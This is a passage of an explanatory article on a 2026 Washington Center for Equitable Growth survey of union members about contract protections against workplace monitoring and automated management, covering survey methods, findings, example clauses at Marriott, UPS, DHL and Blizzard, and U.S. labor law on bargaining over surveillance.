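# The Equitable Growth survey of union contract protections against automated management and workplace surveillance

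## Automated management and union contracts in the United States

*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* is a survey report on what American union members say their contracts require of employers that track or manage them with software. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, wrote the report, and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a nonprofit that funds and publishes economic research, released it on 12 March 2026. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,634 union members in January and February 2025, and 38 percent said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance.

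Hertel-Fernandez calls the subject automated management and surveillance, or AMS. AMS tools are electronic tools that collect data on workers, and software that uses this data to make or inform decisions about their tasks, schedules, pay or discipline. An AMS provision is a contract clause that governs these tools.

The definition combines monitoring with automated decision-making, though an employer can have either without the other. Trucking companies monitor drivers with sensors and cameras in the cab that record the truck's speed and location and whether the driver is watching the road. Office employers install keystroke loggers and programs that record which applications a worker has open. Call centers run software that monitors conversations and rates their tone and content. Automated decision-making covers software that schedules shifts, assigns tasks or flags workers for discipline,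 whether it makes the decision or only recommends one to a manager.

Monitoring in a call center can lead to discipline. Suppose software records an agent's conversation with a customer, scores it for tone and adherence to the script, and adds the scores to the agent's record. A supervisor sees a low average and issues a reprimand. Researchers told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), according to *Digital Surveillance* (2025), that such software may mark agents down for not sounding cheerful when cheerfulness would be out of place, and may register false errors for agents with accents. A supervisor who trusts the score may then discipline an agent for the software's mistake. A union can try to negotiate clauses covering nearly every step: notice before the software is introduced, limits on what it records, access to the record and a chance to correct it, and a right to dispute the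 reprimand.

### How a union contract works

A union contract, or collective bargaining agreement, is a binding agreement between a union and an employer. It sets pay, conditions and procedures for everyone in a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit, including those who never joined the union.

Getting a union contract can take a long time. The National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private employers, requires the union and the employer to bargain in good faith but does not require them to agree. Most new unions fail to reach a first contract within a year, according to *Workers’ resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to unions. When the negotiators reach a deal, the members usually vote on whether to ratify it. The contract then runs for a fixed term. Machinists at John Deere in Georgia,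 for example, won a four-year contract in 2025 with raises of at least 2 percent a year and a $3,000 ratification bonus.

Because contracts run for a fixed term, a union whose four-year contract has no AMS provision may have to wait years for its next full chance to win one, unless the legal duty to bargain requires the employer to negotiate sooner.

Workers enforce a contract mainly through grievances and arbitration. A worker or the union files a grievance, which is a complaint that the employer has broken the contract. Union and management representatives try to settle it, usually in several steps with more senior people at each one. If they fail, the union can take the case to a neutral arbitrator, whose ruling binds both sides.

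Many of these cases concern discipline, because most union contracts allow an employer to punish or dismiss a worker only for "just cause". The employer needs a fair reason backed by evidence, and it normally has to give a warning before imposing harsher penalties. Most nonunion workers in the private sector work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without a good reason. In an earlier report for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024), Hertel-Fernandez argued that just cause keeps monitoring from leading to arbitrary punishment for most unionized workers. The call-center agent with the low tone score could file a grievance, and the employer would have to defend the score as a reason for the reprimand. A contract can therefore restrain the use of AMS tools without mentioning software,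 and a survey limited to AMS provisions will miss some of that protection.

Few American workers have a union contract of any kind. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that 10.0 percent of wage and salary workers, or 14.7 million people, were union members in 2025, down from 20.1 percent in 1983. The rate was 32.9 percent in the public sector and 5.9 percent in the private sector. Another 1.8 million people were not members but held jobs under a union contract, which brings the share with union representation to 11.2 percent. A government shutdown stopped the bureau's household survey in October 2025, so the 2025 figures are eleven-month averages. The missing month seems to have had little effect. When the Economic Policy Institute recalculated the 2024 figures without October, the growth in representation over the year came to 439,000 workers instead of 463,000.

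Even if every union in the country won AMS provisions tomorrow, then, almost nine in ten wage and salary workers would still have none.

### How common the tools are

Until recently, evidence on workplace monitoring usually came from journalists and consulting firms. *The New York Times* found in 2022 that eight of the ten largest private employers tracked their workers' productivity. That year, the market researcher International Data Corporation reported that nearly 70 percent of North American employers with 500 or more staff had monitoring tools. Hertel-Fernandez was wary of such figures because they cover only some kinds of business or are published without a full account of the method. Three newer surveys document their methods more fully.

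The first survey is Hertel-Fernandez's own. In July 2024, YouGov interviewed 1,273 employed adults online from its panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. It weighted the answers to resemble the national workforce, and the margin of error was plus or minus 3.3 percentage points. The questions began "To the best of your knowledge" and asked how regularly an employer used each kind of tool. The table, from Hertel-Fernandez (2024), gives the share of workers who answered "some of the time" or "all the time".

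| Tool | Share of workers |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring of computers, phones or tablets | 52.1% (of those who regularly use them at work) |
| Video cameras | 44.6% |
| Productivity tracking | 36.8% |
| Location tracking | 26.6% |
| **Any monitoring** | **68.5%** |
| Automated schedules | 33.9% |
| Automated task assignment | 32.4% |
| **Either kind of automated assignment** | **39.6%** |

The total is 68.5 percent, which is why his reports sometimes give it as 68 and sometimes as 69. The top row leaves out the 17 percent of workers who do not regularly use such devices on the job. Across the whole workforce, the figure is about 43 percent, roughly the same as for cameras.

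The second survey is the American Job Quality Study, which Jobs for the Future (2025), a workforce nonprofit, ran with the Families & Workers Fund, the W.E. Upjohn Institute and the pollster Gallup. Its sample was far larger, at 18,429 adults who had worked for pay in the previous seven days, interviewed in January and February 2025. But it had only one question on the subject, about how much an employer or client uses technology to monitor the details of a worker's performance. Twelve percent of employees answered "a lot", 14 percent "some" and 16 percent "a little", while 40 percent reported none. The remaining 17 percent were not sure, which suggests, according to Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*, that some employers could explain their tools better.

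Hertel-Fernandez, who collaborated with Gallup on that analysis, treats the 42 percent total as close to his own 37 percent for productivity tracking. The figures are less close than they appear because his counts only tracking that happens at least some of the time, and the larger study's total drops to 26 percent without the "a little" answers.

For the third survey, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, questioned more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90 percent of the American managers said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. More than three-quarters of the Americans reported ten or more of the 15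 tools on the OECD's list.

### Why managers and workers give different figures

The OECD's 90 percent figure is higher than the 42 and 68 percent figures partly because it counts firms rather than workers. It includes any firm that uses at least one tool on some of its staff, while the other figures include only workers who know that a tool affects their own job.

The OECD survey also covers a wider range of tools. Its 15 tools include software that allocates schedules, records working time or checks whether a task is complete. A tool can count even if it only collects data, and it need not use AI. The OECD attributes its high totals to this breadth. The figures are much lower for narrower questions. The TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), from the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, highlights the same survey's finding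 that 55 percent of American firms monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6 percent in Europe.

European data suggest that the breadth of a survey question can affect reported rates of algorithmic management more than who answers it. The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS, 2025) compared several surveys and found that 42.3 percent of EU workers reported algorithmic management in one and 51.3 percent in another, while a survey of enterprises found it in only 14.5 percent of firms. Managers do not always report more of these tools than workers do, so the American gap should not be treated as a measure of how much employers hide.

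Workers may be unaware of some electronic monitoring, because software can run without their noticing and, in most settings, American employers have no obligation to disclose it. Workers can also wrongly assume that a tool is monitoring them. None of the three studies matched workers' answers to their own employers' records, so the size of either error is unknown. The two worker surveys do establish that tens of millions of Americans believe their employer monitors them electronically.

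### Pace, anxiety and injury

The 2024 survey also found that the workers who reported the most productivity tracking reported the most strain. Among those who said their employer tracked their productivity all the time, 46 percent said they had to work faster than was safe or healthy, compared with 15 percent of those who reported no such tracking. The gap in anxiety was smaller, at 53 percent compared with 41 percent. About 9 percent of constantly tracked workers had been injured at work in the past year, compared with about 4 percent of untracked workers, and 7 percent compared with 2 percent had injuries that needed medical attention. The pattern was nearly the same for automated task assignment, with 47 percent compared with 15 percent reporting an unsafe or unhealthy pace, and 10 percent compared with 5 percent reporting injuries.

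Demanding jobs may simply attract more tracking, and a warehouse is riskier than an office with or without it. Hertel-Fernandez therefore adjusted for industry, occupation, size and type of organization, union presence, job tenure and the worker's age, gender, race and education. The injury gap narrowed but remained, at 9.6 percent against 5.2 percent. He acknowledges that the adjustment cannot establish causation, and only 7 percent of the sample, roughly 90 people, reported any injury. The result on pace is more reliable because many more people gave that answer.

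The survey's most relevant finding for contracts is that the relationship between monitoring and unsafe pace or injuries varied with what monitored workers thought the monitoring was for. Hertel-Fernandez found no relationship when workers thought it protected their health and safety or helped them to improve, but a strong one when they thought it served to punish. Of the workers who strongly agreed that their employer used monitoring for discipline, 57 percent said they worked too fast, compared with 14 percent of those who strongly disagreed. The corresponding figures were 67 and 14 percent when the perceived purpose was to discourage workers from raising problems.

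Workers interviewed for the American Job Quality Study differed in how they viewed monitoring. An insurance administrator said her supervisor could see every email and outstanding task, and offered help when a deadline was near. She thought it was a good system. A telecoms technician described trucks that recorded how hard drivers pressed the brake and gas pedals, with a daily report, and called it micromanagement.

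However, purpose here means purpose as the worker sees it. A worker under heavy pressure may well conclude that the tracking is punitive. In that case, the pressure affects the worker's answer about purpose, and the monitoring itself may matter less than it seems.

Other research points the same way but does not close that gap. The GAO reviewed 122 studies and interviewed 11 research, trade and advocacy organizations. Of the 36 studies on physical health, 13 found that digital surveillance can lower the risk of injury, for example through wristbands that detect unsafe movements on construction sites, and four found that it raised the risk. Interviewees mostly attributed the harm to productivity tracking that pushes workers to hurry. Six studies found that surveillance harmed mental health where employers were not open about what they collected or why. This is some reason to think a clause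 requiring notice or explanation could help workers even if it does not reduce surveillance.

### What nobody had counted

Unions have bargained over workplace technology for generations, and the Labor Center at the University of California, Berkeley, keeps an inventory of the resulting contract language. Its examples come from unions of public employees, nurses and professional athletes, among others. The inventory shows that unions can win AMS provisions, but not how many members work under one. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth report, no comprehensive data on this existed. It was also not known whether members knew about the clauses their unions had won.

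In the 2024 survey, union members reported more monitoring than nonunion workers did. Hertel-Fernandez could not tell whether their employers used more monitoring tools or whether union contracts had forced those employers to disclose tools that other employers did not. This made it more important to know what the contracts require, and in the 2025 survey he asked union members directly.

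## How the survey was done and what it found

Hertel-Fernandez ran the 2025 survey with Max Kiefel of Harvard University and Alan Yan of the University of California, Berkeley. The contract questions were a small part of the survey, and the three first used the interviews to study how union members voted in the 2024 presidential election. An ordinary national survey of 1,500 workers would have suited neither purpose because it would reach only about 150 union members, too few to compare unions or industries.

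### From 3,122 interviews to 1,634 union members

YouGov interviewed 3,122 people between 24 January and 12 February 2025. *The Varied Voice of Labor*, the election report by Hertel-Fernandez, Kiefel and Yan (2025), includes only 3,000 respondents, of whom 1,634 were union members and 1,366 were nonunion workers. YouGov presumably dropped the other 122 when it matched the completed interviews to the population and kept the closest fits.

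Matching is a substitute for random sampling, which picks names by chance from a complete list of the population. Pollsters seldom have contact details for everyone on such a list, and refusals make random sampling expensive. YouGov (2026) instead starts with a detailed description of the population and looks for people on its panel who fit it.

YouGov based the union sample on the 2022 Current Population Survey, the monthly government survey behind the official union membership figures. That survey covers about 60,000 households and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, counts as a union member anyone who belongs to a labor union or a similar employee association at work. YouGov divided the survey's records into groups and drew at random from each group, with records that represented more people more likely to be chosen. It then matched each chosen record to the respondent closest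 in gender, age, race and education. If a record described a 52-year-old Black woman with a two-year degree, for example, YouGov used the answers of the respondent who best fit that description.

YouGov built a second sample, of employed adults, in the same way, then moved the union members in it to the union sample. The totals are consistent with two samples of 1,500 and 134 members moved. These figures are inferred, but 134 would be 9 percent of the employed adults, close to the national union membership rate.

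Matches are rarely exact, so YouGov also weighted the answers, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. For example, if members under 35 made up 24 percent of all union members but only 20 percent of the sample, each respondent under 35 would count as 1.2 people.

YouGov combined several characteristics into a single number, the propensity score, so that it could balance them all at once. It pooled the respondents with the government records and used a statistical model to estimate how likely each person was to come from the records rather than the survey, given their age, gender, race, education, region and full-time or part-time status. People with high scores were underrepresented in the survey. YouGov divided the records into ten equal groups by score and weighted the respondents so that each score range also made up a tenth of the survey. It then adjusted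 the weights to balance combinations of gender, age, race and education.

These steps make the sample resemble union members on the characteristics YouGov used. The results also depend on the assumption that union members who join survey panels would answer like other members of the same age, education and so on. YouGov considers this plausible in most cases because it usually matches on many variables. Here it matched on four and weighted on six, and neither set included the member's industry or union. Reported coverage differed widely between unions, so if the panel had too many members of one large union, the national figure could be inaccurate and the weights might not correct it.

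The panel also leaves out people who never use a computer, and it may include some who click through surveys for the reward. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* warns that such respondents can cause large errors, particularly on questions about rare behavior.

Thirty-eight percent of the union members surveyed reported an AMS provision, with a margin of error from chance alone of about 3 percentage points either way. This margin is estimated from the standard error of 1.4 points that Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues give for another answer, which about 39 percent of the same members chose. There were 14.3 million union members in 2024, so 38 percent would be about 5.4 million people.

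### The contract question

The survey asked members whether, to the best of their knowledge, the current contract at their main job required their employer to do any of six things. They could tick as many as applied, or choose "don't know or not sure" or "none of the above". Thirty-eight percent ticked at least one of the six and 42 percent did not know, which leaves about 20 percent who chose "none of the above".

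The text of the Washington Center for Equitable Growth report gives shares for notice, explanation and correction, and a range of 12 to 18 percent for the other three provisions. Its appendix gives figures for all six, but only among the 985 members who could say when their union last negotiated the contract. The table shows both sets of figures.

| Provision | What the employer must do | All 1,634 members | The 985 members |
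| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Tell workers before introducing new monitoring or tracking tools | 23% | 20.6% |
| Explanation | Explain how it will use the data | 18% | 16.6% |
| Limits on collection | Restrict what data the tools collect | 12–18% | 14.6% |
| Access | Let workers see the data | 12–18% | 13.0% |
| Correction | Let workers correct the data | 12% | 11.9% |
| Dispute | Let workers dispute decisions made with the data | 12–18% | 16.6% |
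| **At least one** | | **38%** | **34.7%** |

Notice is the most common provision in both columns. The report's summary lists access as the least common, but its text and appendix indicate that it is correction. The two differ by about one percentage point among the 985 members, which is too small a difference to rank them with any confidence.

All six options refer to "electronic monitoring or automated tools for tracking workers", which describes surveillance better than automated management. A member whose contract regulates scheduling software but not tracking might reasonably have ticked none of them. The question also did not ask whether the employer used these tools, so the 38 percent can include members whose contracts regulate tools their employer has never used.

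A checklist may also have lowered the figures. Lau and Kennedy (2019), in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, asked 4,581 American adults about misfortunes such as losing a job or being overcharged by a mechanic. A random half saw a checklist, and the other half answered yes or no to each item. The checklist produced rates 8 percentage points lower on average. YouGov found a median gap of 4 points in a similar experiment. In another, it asked people which drinks they had ever tried. Among those who saw a checklist, 93 percent ticked water, compared with 99 percent of those who answered a separate question about it.

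Some union members probably skipped provisions they knew were in their contract. Asking about each provision separately would probably have raised the figures, but not necessarily made them more accurate. Many members have never read their contract, and if asked directly whether it lets them correct data, some might guess yes because it sounds like something a union would want.

The ranking of the provisions is more reliable than their percentages, because the question format hardly changed the order of the items in Lau and Kennedy's experiment. People tend to favor the first item on a checklist, by an average of 3 points across the Pew surveys that Lau and Kennedy examined. Notice comes first in the question as Hertel-Fernandez prints it, and he does not say whether YouGov shuffled the options. But notice leads explanation by 5 points, more than that average advantage. The right to dispute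 decisions comes last on the printed list and still ties for second among the 985 members.

### How many provisions members reported

Members who reported any provision often reported several. The appendix gives this distribution for all 1,634 members:

| Number of provisions | Share of members |
| --- | --- |
| None, or don't know | 62.1% |
| One | 10.8% |
| Two | 9.1% |
| Three | 8.4% |
| Four | 5.3% |
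| Five | 1.3% |
| Six | 3.1% |

Hertel-Fernandez writes that three or more provisions were "quite rare for most unions" and concludes that most contracts are not very extensive on the subject. The last four rows add up to 18.1 percent of all members, which is indeed low. But only 38 percent reported any provision, so nearly half of those who did reported at least three. Members who reported any provision reported about 2.6 on average.

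The provisions also tend to appear together. If the same number of ticks had been spread at random among the members who answered the question, about 87 percent of them would have had at least one, but only about 65 percent did. One likely reason is that unions negotiate these rights as a package, since a right to correct data is of little use to a worker who cannot see the data. Another is that some respondents tick boxes freely. More than twice as many respondents ticked six provisions as ticked five, which could reflect a few very thorough contracts or people who ticked the whole list without reading it.

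The distribution also shows that the 23 percent for notice is a share of all members. The report's wording is ambiguous, because it introduces the figure with "Of the 58 percent of union members who could answer this question", which could mean 23 percent of those who answered. Multiplying each number of provisions by the share of members with that many, then adding the results, gives an average of almost exactly one provision per member. The percentages for the six provisions should therefore add up to about 100 if they are shares of all members, or about 173 if they are shares of only the 58 percent who answered. They cannot add up to more than 113, because notice is at 23 percent and none of the other five is above 18.

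### The 42 percent who did not know

"Don't know" was the most common answer, and the national estimate depends heavily on how one treats it. If everyone who did answer was right about their contract, which is a generous assumption, the share of members with at least one provision is 38 percent plus 42 percent times the share of unsure members who have one. The survey did not measure that last share, so the table shows the estimate under three assumptions about it.

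| Assumption about unsure members | At least one provision | Notice | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of them has it | 38% | 23% | 12% |
| They have it as often as members who answered | about 65% | about 40% | about 21% |
| All of them have it | 80% | 65% | 54% |

The first and last rows are the extremes, which can be calculated without contract files or further interviews. If the members who answered were right, the true figure must lie between them. The middle row drops the unsure members and divides 38 by 58, which relies on an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". This assumption yields a single number, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that it may make the result much less credible, because the data cannot show whether people who did not answer resemble those who did.

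A larger survey would not narrow the range. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) presents Dominitz and Manski's formula, derived for polls, for the worst-case error of an estimate halfway between the extremes. Here the halfway point is 59 percent, and the formula gives a typical error of up to 21 points. Almost all of that error comes from the missing answers, so the figure would still be 21 points with a million respondents and the same share of "don't know" answers.

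The middle row is probably too high. A member needs to know about only one clause to report a provision, but has to know the whole contract fairly well to rule out all six. Members without any provision may therefore be more likely to answer "don't know", which would make provisions rarer among unsure members than among those who answered. Notice clauses could widen this difference, since employers that follow them tell workers about new tools, and some members will learn of the clause that way. But plenty of members pay no attention to their contract whatever it contains, and Hertel-Fernandez attributes the "don't know" answers to members not engaging enough with their contracts. If that is the main reason, provisions may be about as common among unsure members as among the rest.

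He effectively uses the first row for his headline figure of 38 percent, which is reasonable because he set out to measure the protections that members think they have. He expects those beliefs to shape how members approach their jobs and deal with their employers. The call-center agent with the low tone score is unlikely to demand a correction if she doesn't know her contract allows one. Treating 38 percent as a measure of reported coverage requires no assumption about what the other contracts contain.

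Members' answers are misleading when readers take them as a measure of how many members' contracts actually contain a provision. Hertel-Fernandez invites that reading when he writes that a majority of union members "report lacking" AMS provisions. Only about 20 percent reported that. He reaches a majority only by adding the 42 percent who did not know. If more than about 29 percent of those unsure members had a provision, most members overall would have one.

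He also counts "don't know" as zero when he analyzes which members are more likely to report provisions, and notes that leaving out the members who gave that answer produces similar results. The comparisons between groups therefore seem to depend little on this choice, but the national figure rises from 38 to about 65 percent when those members are left out.

A clause can restrain an employer even if most workers have never heard of it, because a union representative who knows the contract can object to a new camera system or file a grievance over the data it collects.

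## Rights to notice and explanation, and the duty to bargain

Union representatives need to know about a new camera system before they can object to it, so the value of a notice provision depends on who receives the notice, what it must include and how long before the launch it arrives. Employers can give notice without explaining how they will use the data. If an employer announces only that cameras will go up in the loading bay on 1 June, the workers there still do not know whether the cameras are for investigating thefts or timing their breaks.

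The union needs a right to consultation, bargaining or consent to have a say in the decision. Notice and an explanation do not give it one. The table describes each right on its own, without support from any other clause or law.

| Right | What the employer must do | If the union objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Announce the tool before using it | The employer can go ahead |
| Explanation | Say what it will use the data for | The employer can go ahead |
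| Consultation | Meet the union and hear its views | The employer can go ahead after the meeting |
| Bargaining | Negotiate in good faith | The employer must keep negotiating, and can usually act alone only after a deadlock |
| Consent | Get the union's agreement | The employer cannot use the tool |

*Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology* (Kresge, 2020), written for the Berkeley Labor Center, reviews contract language going back to the 1940s. Advance notice was the most common right unions had won over the introduction of technology. Some contracts even let the union or the workers decide whether to adopt the technology.

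A few contracts also list what a notice letter must contain. Kresge points to a 2016 contract at Vassar College, whose list includes the nature of the change, the jobs and departments affected, the number of employees the new work will need and a timeline. These details are mostly about jobs and include very little about data, so an employer could complete such a letter for a keystroke logger without mentioning who will see the logs.

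Contracts tend to require employers to notify the union, whereas the 2025 survey question was whether the employer had to tell workers. A member whose union received notice but didn't pass it on could reasonably leave that box unchecked. Many clauses also cover new technology in general without mentioning monitoring, so members may not connect them with the question.

### Clauses at hotels, delivery companies and a game studio

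The best-known notice clause came out of a dispute over an app that Marriott's housekeepers had to follow. According to Fortune, the app sent them back and forth between floors even when rooms down the hall needed cleaning. The housekeepers worried that their bosses would discipline them for finishing late. In 2018 their union, UNITE HERE, which represents hotel and casino workers, struck Marriott hotels in eight cities, partly over technology like this.

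The contract that ended the strike requires 165 days' notice before a hotel introduces new technology. It requires only 30 days' notice for changing or expanding technology already in use before the agreement, according to The Meeting Magazines, a trade publisher. A union technology committee receives the notice and can bargain over how the hotel uses the technology. Workers who lose their jobs to automation get preference for other openings at the hotel.

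UNITE HERE calls this "midcycle bargaining" because the talks take place while the contract is in force. The union does not have to predict in 2018 which apps a hotel will want in 2022, or wait for the contract to expire before negotiating over them. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's *Lifting Up Worker Voice on Technology*, an account of the union's own program, reports more than one hundred such negotiations in seven years. The clause is therefore in use, but the count does not measure how often the union changed an employer's plans.

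The 2023 contract between UPS and the Teamsters, who represent its drivers and package handlers, defines technological change in Article 6, Section 4 as a meaningful change in equipment or materials that meaningfully changes the work, wages, hours or working conditions of a group of workers, or reduces their number. A joint committee of the company and the union reviews planned changes, according to *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

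UPS must also send the union written details and meet with it. The company normally cannot introduce the change until it has given 45 days' notice and held the meeting, according to the Teamsters' *UPS National Master Tentative Agreement* (2023), the union's summary for members. Disputes that the meeting does not resolve go to the grievance procedure. UPS must bargain over drones and driverless vehicles. Another part of Article 6 limits the use of tracking data in discipline.

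The Teamsters' 2026 contract with the delivery company DHL has a much weaker clause. Its new Article 27, printed in the Teamsters' *Summary of Tentative National Master DHL Agreement* (2026), applies when DHL makes technological changes "as it deems necessary". DHL must notify the union, explain the "nature and effect" of the changes and train the workers. The article sets no notice period and does not require DHL to bargain. It prohibits driverless trucks and vans until the end of March 2030. When members ratified the contract in May, the Teamsters (2026) announced "robust safeguards" against AI routing systems that undermine seniority. Article 27 does not mention routing, so any such safeguards must be elsewhere in the agreement.

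New York's hotel workers won stronger protections in the same month. Their old contract let hotels introduce new technology without negotiating. The new one, which runs from July 2026 to June 2034, requires 120 days' notice and bargaining before any change involving new technology or AI, according to *Enhanced job security*, a summary by their union, the Hotel & Gaming Trades Council.

In September 2026, 1,900 workers at Blizzard, the Microsoft-owned studio behind *World of Warcraft*, won their first contracts. Labor Notes' *Video Game Workers Win First Contract at Microsoft-Owned Blizzard* (2026) reports that the company must discuss, evaluate and bargain over the impact of AI on their work. Bargaining over impact usually means negotiating over issues like workload, training and layoffs after the company has decided to adopt a tool, so this requirement may leave the decision to Microsoft.

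### What the law requires without a clause

Unions have some of these rights even if their contracts never mention technology. Under the National Labor Relations Act, a private employer must bargain with its workers' union over "mandatory subjects", which are wages, hours and other conditions of employment. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer breaks the law by changing a mandatory subject before bargaining over it. In practice this also gives unions a right to notice, because they can't bargain over a change they haven't heard about.

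The duty to bargain does not give the union a veto, because if both sides negotiate in good faith and reach an impasse, the employer can usually impose its final offer, unless the contract already settles the disputed point. Employers do not have to bargain over some business decisions, such as closing part of a company, but they must still bargain over the effects on workers.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the act, applied the duty to surveillance in *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997). Workers had found a hidden camera in a restroom air vent. The Board compared such cameras with drug tests and polygraphs, which it already treated as mandatory subjects, and held that the company had to bargain over installing and using them. Hidden cameras change working conditions and can lead to workers losing their jobs, and the Board did not consider their use a decision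 about the basic direction of the business.

Much of that reasoning would apply to a keystroke logger or a program that scores phone calls. But the case was about hidden cameras, and an employer can argue that tools in plain view are different. In *The Invisible Web at Work*, law professors Bales and Stone (2020) called for "a clear duty on employers" to disclose AI-linked surveillance and bargain over it, which suggests they did not think existing law was clear enough.

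Winning such a case may also do little for the workers caught on camera. The brewer Anheuser-Busch installed hidden cameras without bargaining and then fired several workers for misconduct the cameras had recorded. The Board found that the company had broken the law, but in 2007 it refused to order their reinstatement because the company had fired them for cause.

A union can also demand information. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Acme Industrial* (1967) that an employer must provide information that is probably relevant to the union's work, including handling grievances. The Board presumes that information about the pay and conditions of workers in the bargaining unit is relevant, but the union has to justify other requests. For the call-center agent with the low tone score, the union could ask for the recording, the scoring rules and the scores of other agents, whether or not they were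 reprimanded.

The employer might reply that the scoring formula is the vendor's trade secret. Confidentiality can justify withholding material. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court sided with a company that refused to give a union its aptitude tests, or to release workers' scores without their consent. But the employer normally has to offer an alternative, such as letting a union expert inspect the system under a confidentiality agreement.

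This legal right resembles an explanation provision, but the union has to request the information and know what to request. If the employer refuses, the union must bring the case to the NLRB, which can take years. A contract can shorten the process. Under its contract, DHL has 15 days to answer a written request for information relevant to a grievance, if the grievance makes specific factual allegations.

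In October 2022 the NLRB's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed a broader rule in a memo on electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. She wanted the Board to presume that an employer was breaking the law if its monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to keep a reasonable worker from organizing or taking part in other protected activity. An employer could defend itself by showing a sufficient business need. Even then, it would normally have to tell workers which tools it used, why, and what it did with the information.

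Abruzzo's proposed rule would have given many workers notice and an explanation without a union contract. But a general counsel only chooses which cases to prosecute and what to argue in them. The Board must adopt any new rule, and it never adopted this one. William Cowen, the acting general counsel under President Trump, withdrew the memo in February 2025. The withdrawal did not affect *Colgate-Palmolive*, because it is a Board ruling.

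### Management rights and waiver

A union can give up its right to bargain over a subject while a contract lasts. Employers usually seek this through a management-rights clause, which lists decisions they can make alone, such as hiring, setting work rules or buying equipment. These clauses are often broad, and many unions signed theirs long before AI was a workplace concern.

If a contract lets the employer "introduce new or improved equipment and methods", whether the employer can legally install keystroke loggers without telling the union depends on how specific the clause has to be. The NLRB has changed its position on this twice since 2019.

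Under the older test, the union keeps its right to bargain unless it has clearly and unmistakably waived that right. For a waiver, the contract must "unequivocally and specifically" express a shared intention to let the employer act alone on that subject, according to Board language quoted by the law firm Proskauer. The equipment clause does not mention monitoring, so the union would probably win.

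In *MV Transportation* (2019), the Board replaced that test with contract coverage, under which it decides whether the employer's action falls within the ordinary meaning of a power that the contract grants. A keystroke logger is arguably new equipment or a new method, so the employer would have a good chance of winning under this test.

Supporters of contract coverage argue that the parties have already bargained. If the union agreed that the employer could choose its equipment, perhaps in return for higher pay, the Board should enforce that deal as a court would enforce any other contract. Supporters of the waiver test answer that federal law gives workers the right to bargain, and that a union should not lose that right on a subject nobody discussed because of general contract language. This argument seems particularly strong for AI, because a union that accepted an equipment clause in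 2010 could hardly have been bargaining over software that reads facial expressions.

The Board returned to the waiver test in *Endurance Environmental Solutions* in December 2024. NLRB's *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard* notes that the Board had used the test for more than 70 years before 2019, with the Supreme Court's endorsement. The test still applied in late September 2026, but probably won't for long. The Senate confirmed a third Republican member in August, and on 23 September the new majority overturned a precedent for the first time, on how employers may discipline workers for outbursts. According to the law firm Benesch, the general counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked the Board in *HPC Industrial Group* to return to *MV Transportation*. Another firm, Taft, expects in *A New NLRB Majority* that the Board will agree, but that a backlog of cases will slow it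 down.

Even under the waiver test, an employer that loses before the Board may win on appeal. The NLRB's *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard* (2019) notes that several federal appeals courts have rejected the test, including the District of Columbia Circuit, which can review any Board ruling. An employer with enough money and time can appeal there.

The wording of a notice clause can also affect the duty to bargain. DHL's Article 27 requires notice of technological changes that the company makes "as it deems necessary". DHL could argue that the union agreed to let it make those changes without bargaining, as long as it gives notice. That argument would be fairly strong under contract coverage but weaker under the waiver test, at least for surveillance, which the article never mentions. A union can avoid the problem by adding a sentence that preserves its right to bargain.

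Employers can adapt their contracts as well. After *Endurance*, the law firm Jackson Lewis told employers in *Uphill Battle for Employer Unilateral Changes* that they needed detailed and comprehensive management-rights clauses. If employers follow this advice, unions will increasingly have to decide in bargaining whether to accept a clause that names monitoring and AI, and what to ask for in return.

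### Government employees

The National Labor Relations Act does not cover government employees, who make up about half of all union members. For state and local workers, bargaining rights, such as a teacher's right to bargain over classroom cameras, depend on the state. California and New York require public employers to bargain and have their own labor boards to enforce the duty. Other states give bargaining rights only to certain occupations, often police officers and firefighters, while North Carolina prohibits state and local governments from signing union contracts.

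A separate 1978 law gives federal employees much narrower bargaining rights. An agency decides its internal security practices, which can include cameras, and can choose whether to negotiate over the technology it uses for its work. It generally has to bargain only over the procedures for carrying out such decisions and over arrangements for the employees they harm. For example, a federal union might negotiate advance notice of a monitoring system but not whether the agency buys it.

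Many federal workers have since lost even that. President Trump, citing national security, excluded many agencies from the 1978 law in March 2025 and more that August. The Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies then canceled most of their union contracts. Unions sued, and the House of Representatives voted in December 2025 to restore bargaining rights, but a House vote alone could not reverse the orders. YouGov finished its interviews six weeks before the first order, so some federal employees who reported AMS provisions were describing contracts that their agencies later canceled.

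### New software on old cameras

Most notice clauses apply to new technology, but an employer can change what a tool does without replacing it. Suppose a warehouse contract permits cameras "for safety and security" and requires 60 days' notice of "new monitoring technology". For three years, supervisors have looked at footage only after an accident or a theft. The employer then buys AI software that analyzes live video from the same cameras. The software identifies each worker, measures their time away from a workstation and sends supervisors a daily list. The employer gives no notice, and the union files a grievance.

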